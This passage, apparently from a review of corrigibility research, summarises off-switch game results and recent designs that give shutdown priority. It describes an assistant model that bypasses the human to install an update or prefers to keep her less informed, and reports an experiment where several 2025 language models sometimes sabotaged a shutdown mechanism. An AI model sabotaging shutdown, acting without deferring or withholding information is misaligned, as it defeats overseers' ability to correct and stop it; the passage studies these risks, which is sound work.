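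Garber and colleagues prove that allowing an assistant just one more message can change it from always waiting to almost never waiting, even though more messages never lower the best payoff. If the assistant can report everything it has seen, however, it can always defer.

A smaller example of ours shows why. The assistant sees which of three updates is ready and the human sees which of three computers she is using. All nine combinations are equally likely:

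| Her computer | Update A | Update B | Update C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5 | +10 | +5 |
| 2 | +10 | −5 | +5 |
| 3 | −4 | −4 | −2 |

| What the assistant can send | Its best policy | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Always wait | 2.22 |
| One of two messages | Say whether it is A or B and wait; install C without asking | 3.11 |
| One of three messages | Name the update and always wait | 3.33 |

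With no messages, she couldn't tell A from B even if the assistant installed C without asking, so the assistant would gain too little to justify the risk on computer 3. With two messages, she can tell A from B as long as C never comes up, so the assistant handles C without asking her. Waiting every time would then give at most 2.78. With a third message, the assistant no longer needs to bypass her.

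In these examples, the human draws conclusions from the fact that the assistant is asking. Garber and colleagues also consider a human who ignores this and relies only on what she sees. Giving her more information can still make the assistant defer less, and in this case it can also lower the payoff, so the assistant may prefer to keep her less informed.

Garber and colleagues argue that an assistant that avoids shutdown only when this raises the human's payoff is still a concern, because the payoff in a model may leave out some of what the human cares about. Their game also has a single round and no penalty for using the human's attention, and they don't know how often cases like their examples arise in practice.

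### Making obedience come first

Some recent designs keep an agent correctable without relying on uncertainty. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) alters a goal so that the agent shuts down when told to, neither prevents nor causes that instruction, and otherwise pursues the original goal. *The Oversight Game* (2025) models the balance between human oversight and an AI system's autonomy without having the system learn the human's reward function.

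*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* gives shutdown instructions absolute priority over every other task, because a valuable enough task could outweigh any finite bonus for obeying. The paper cites an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues warned language models that starting the next task would trigger a shutdown. Several models from 2025, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks.

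An agent with this priority would accept shutdown even after learning everything it could about the human's values. But it would also obey when the human was plainly wrong, so the car in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example would switch itself off if the toddler told it to.
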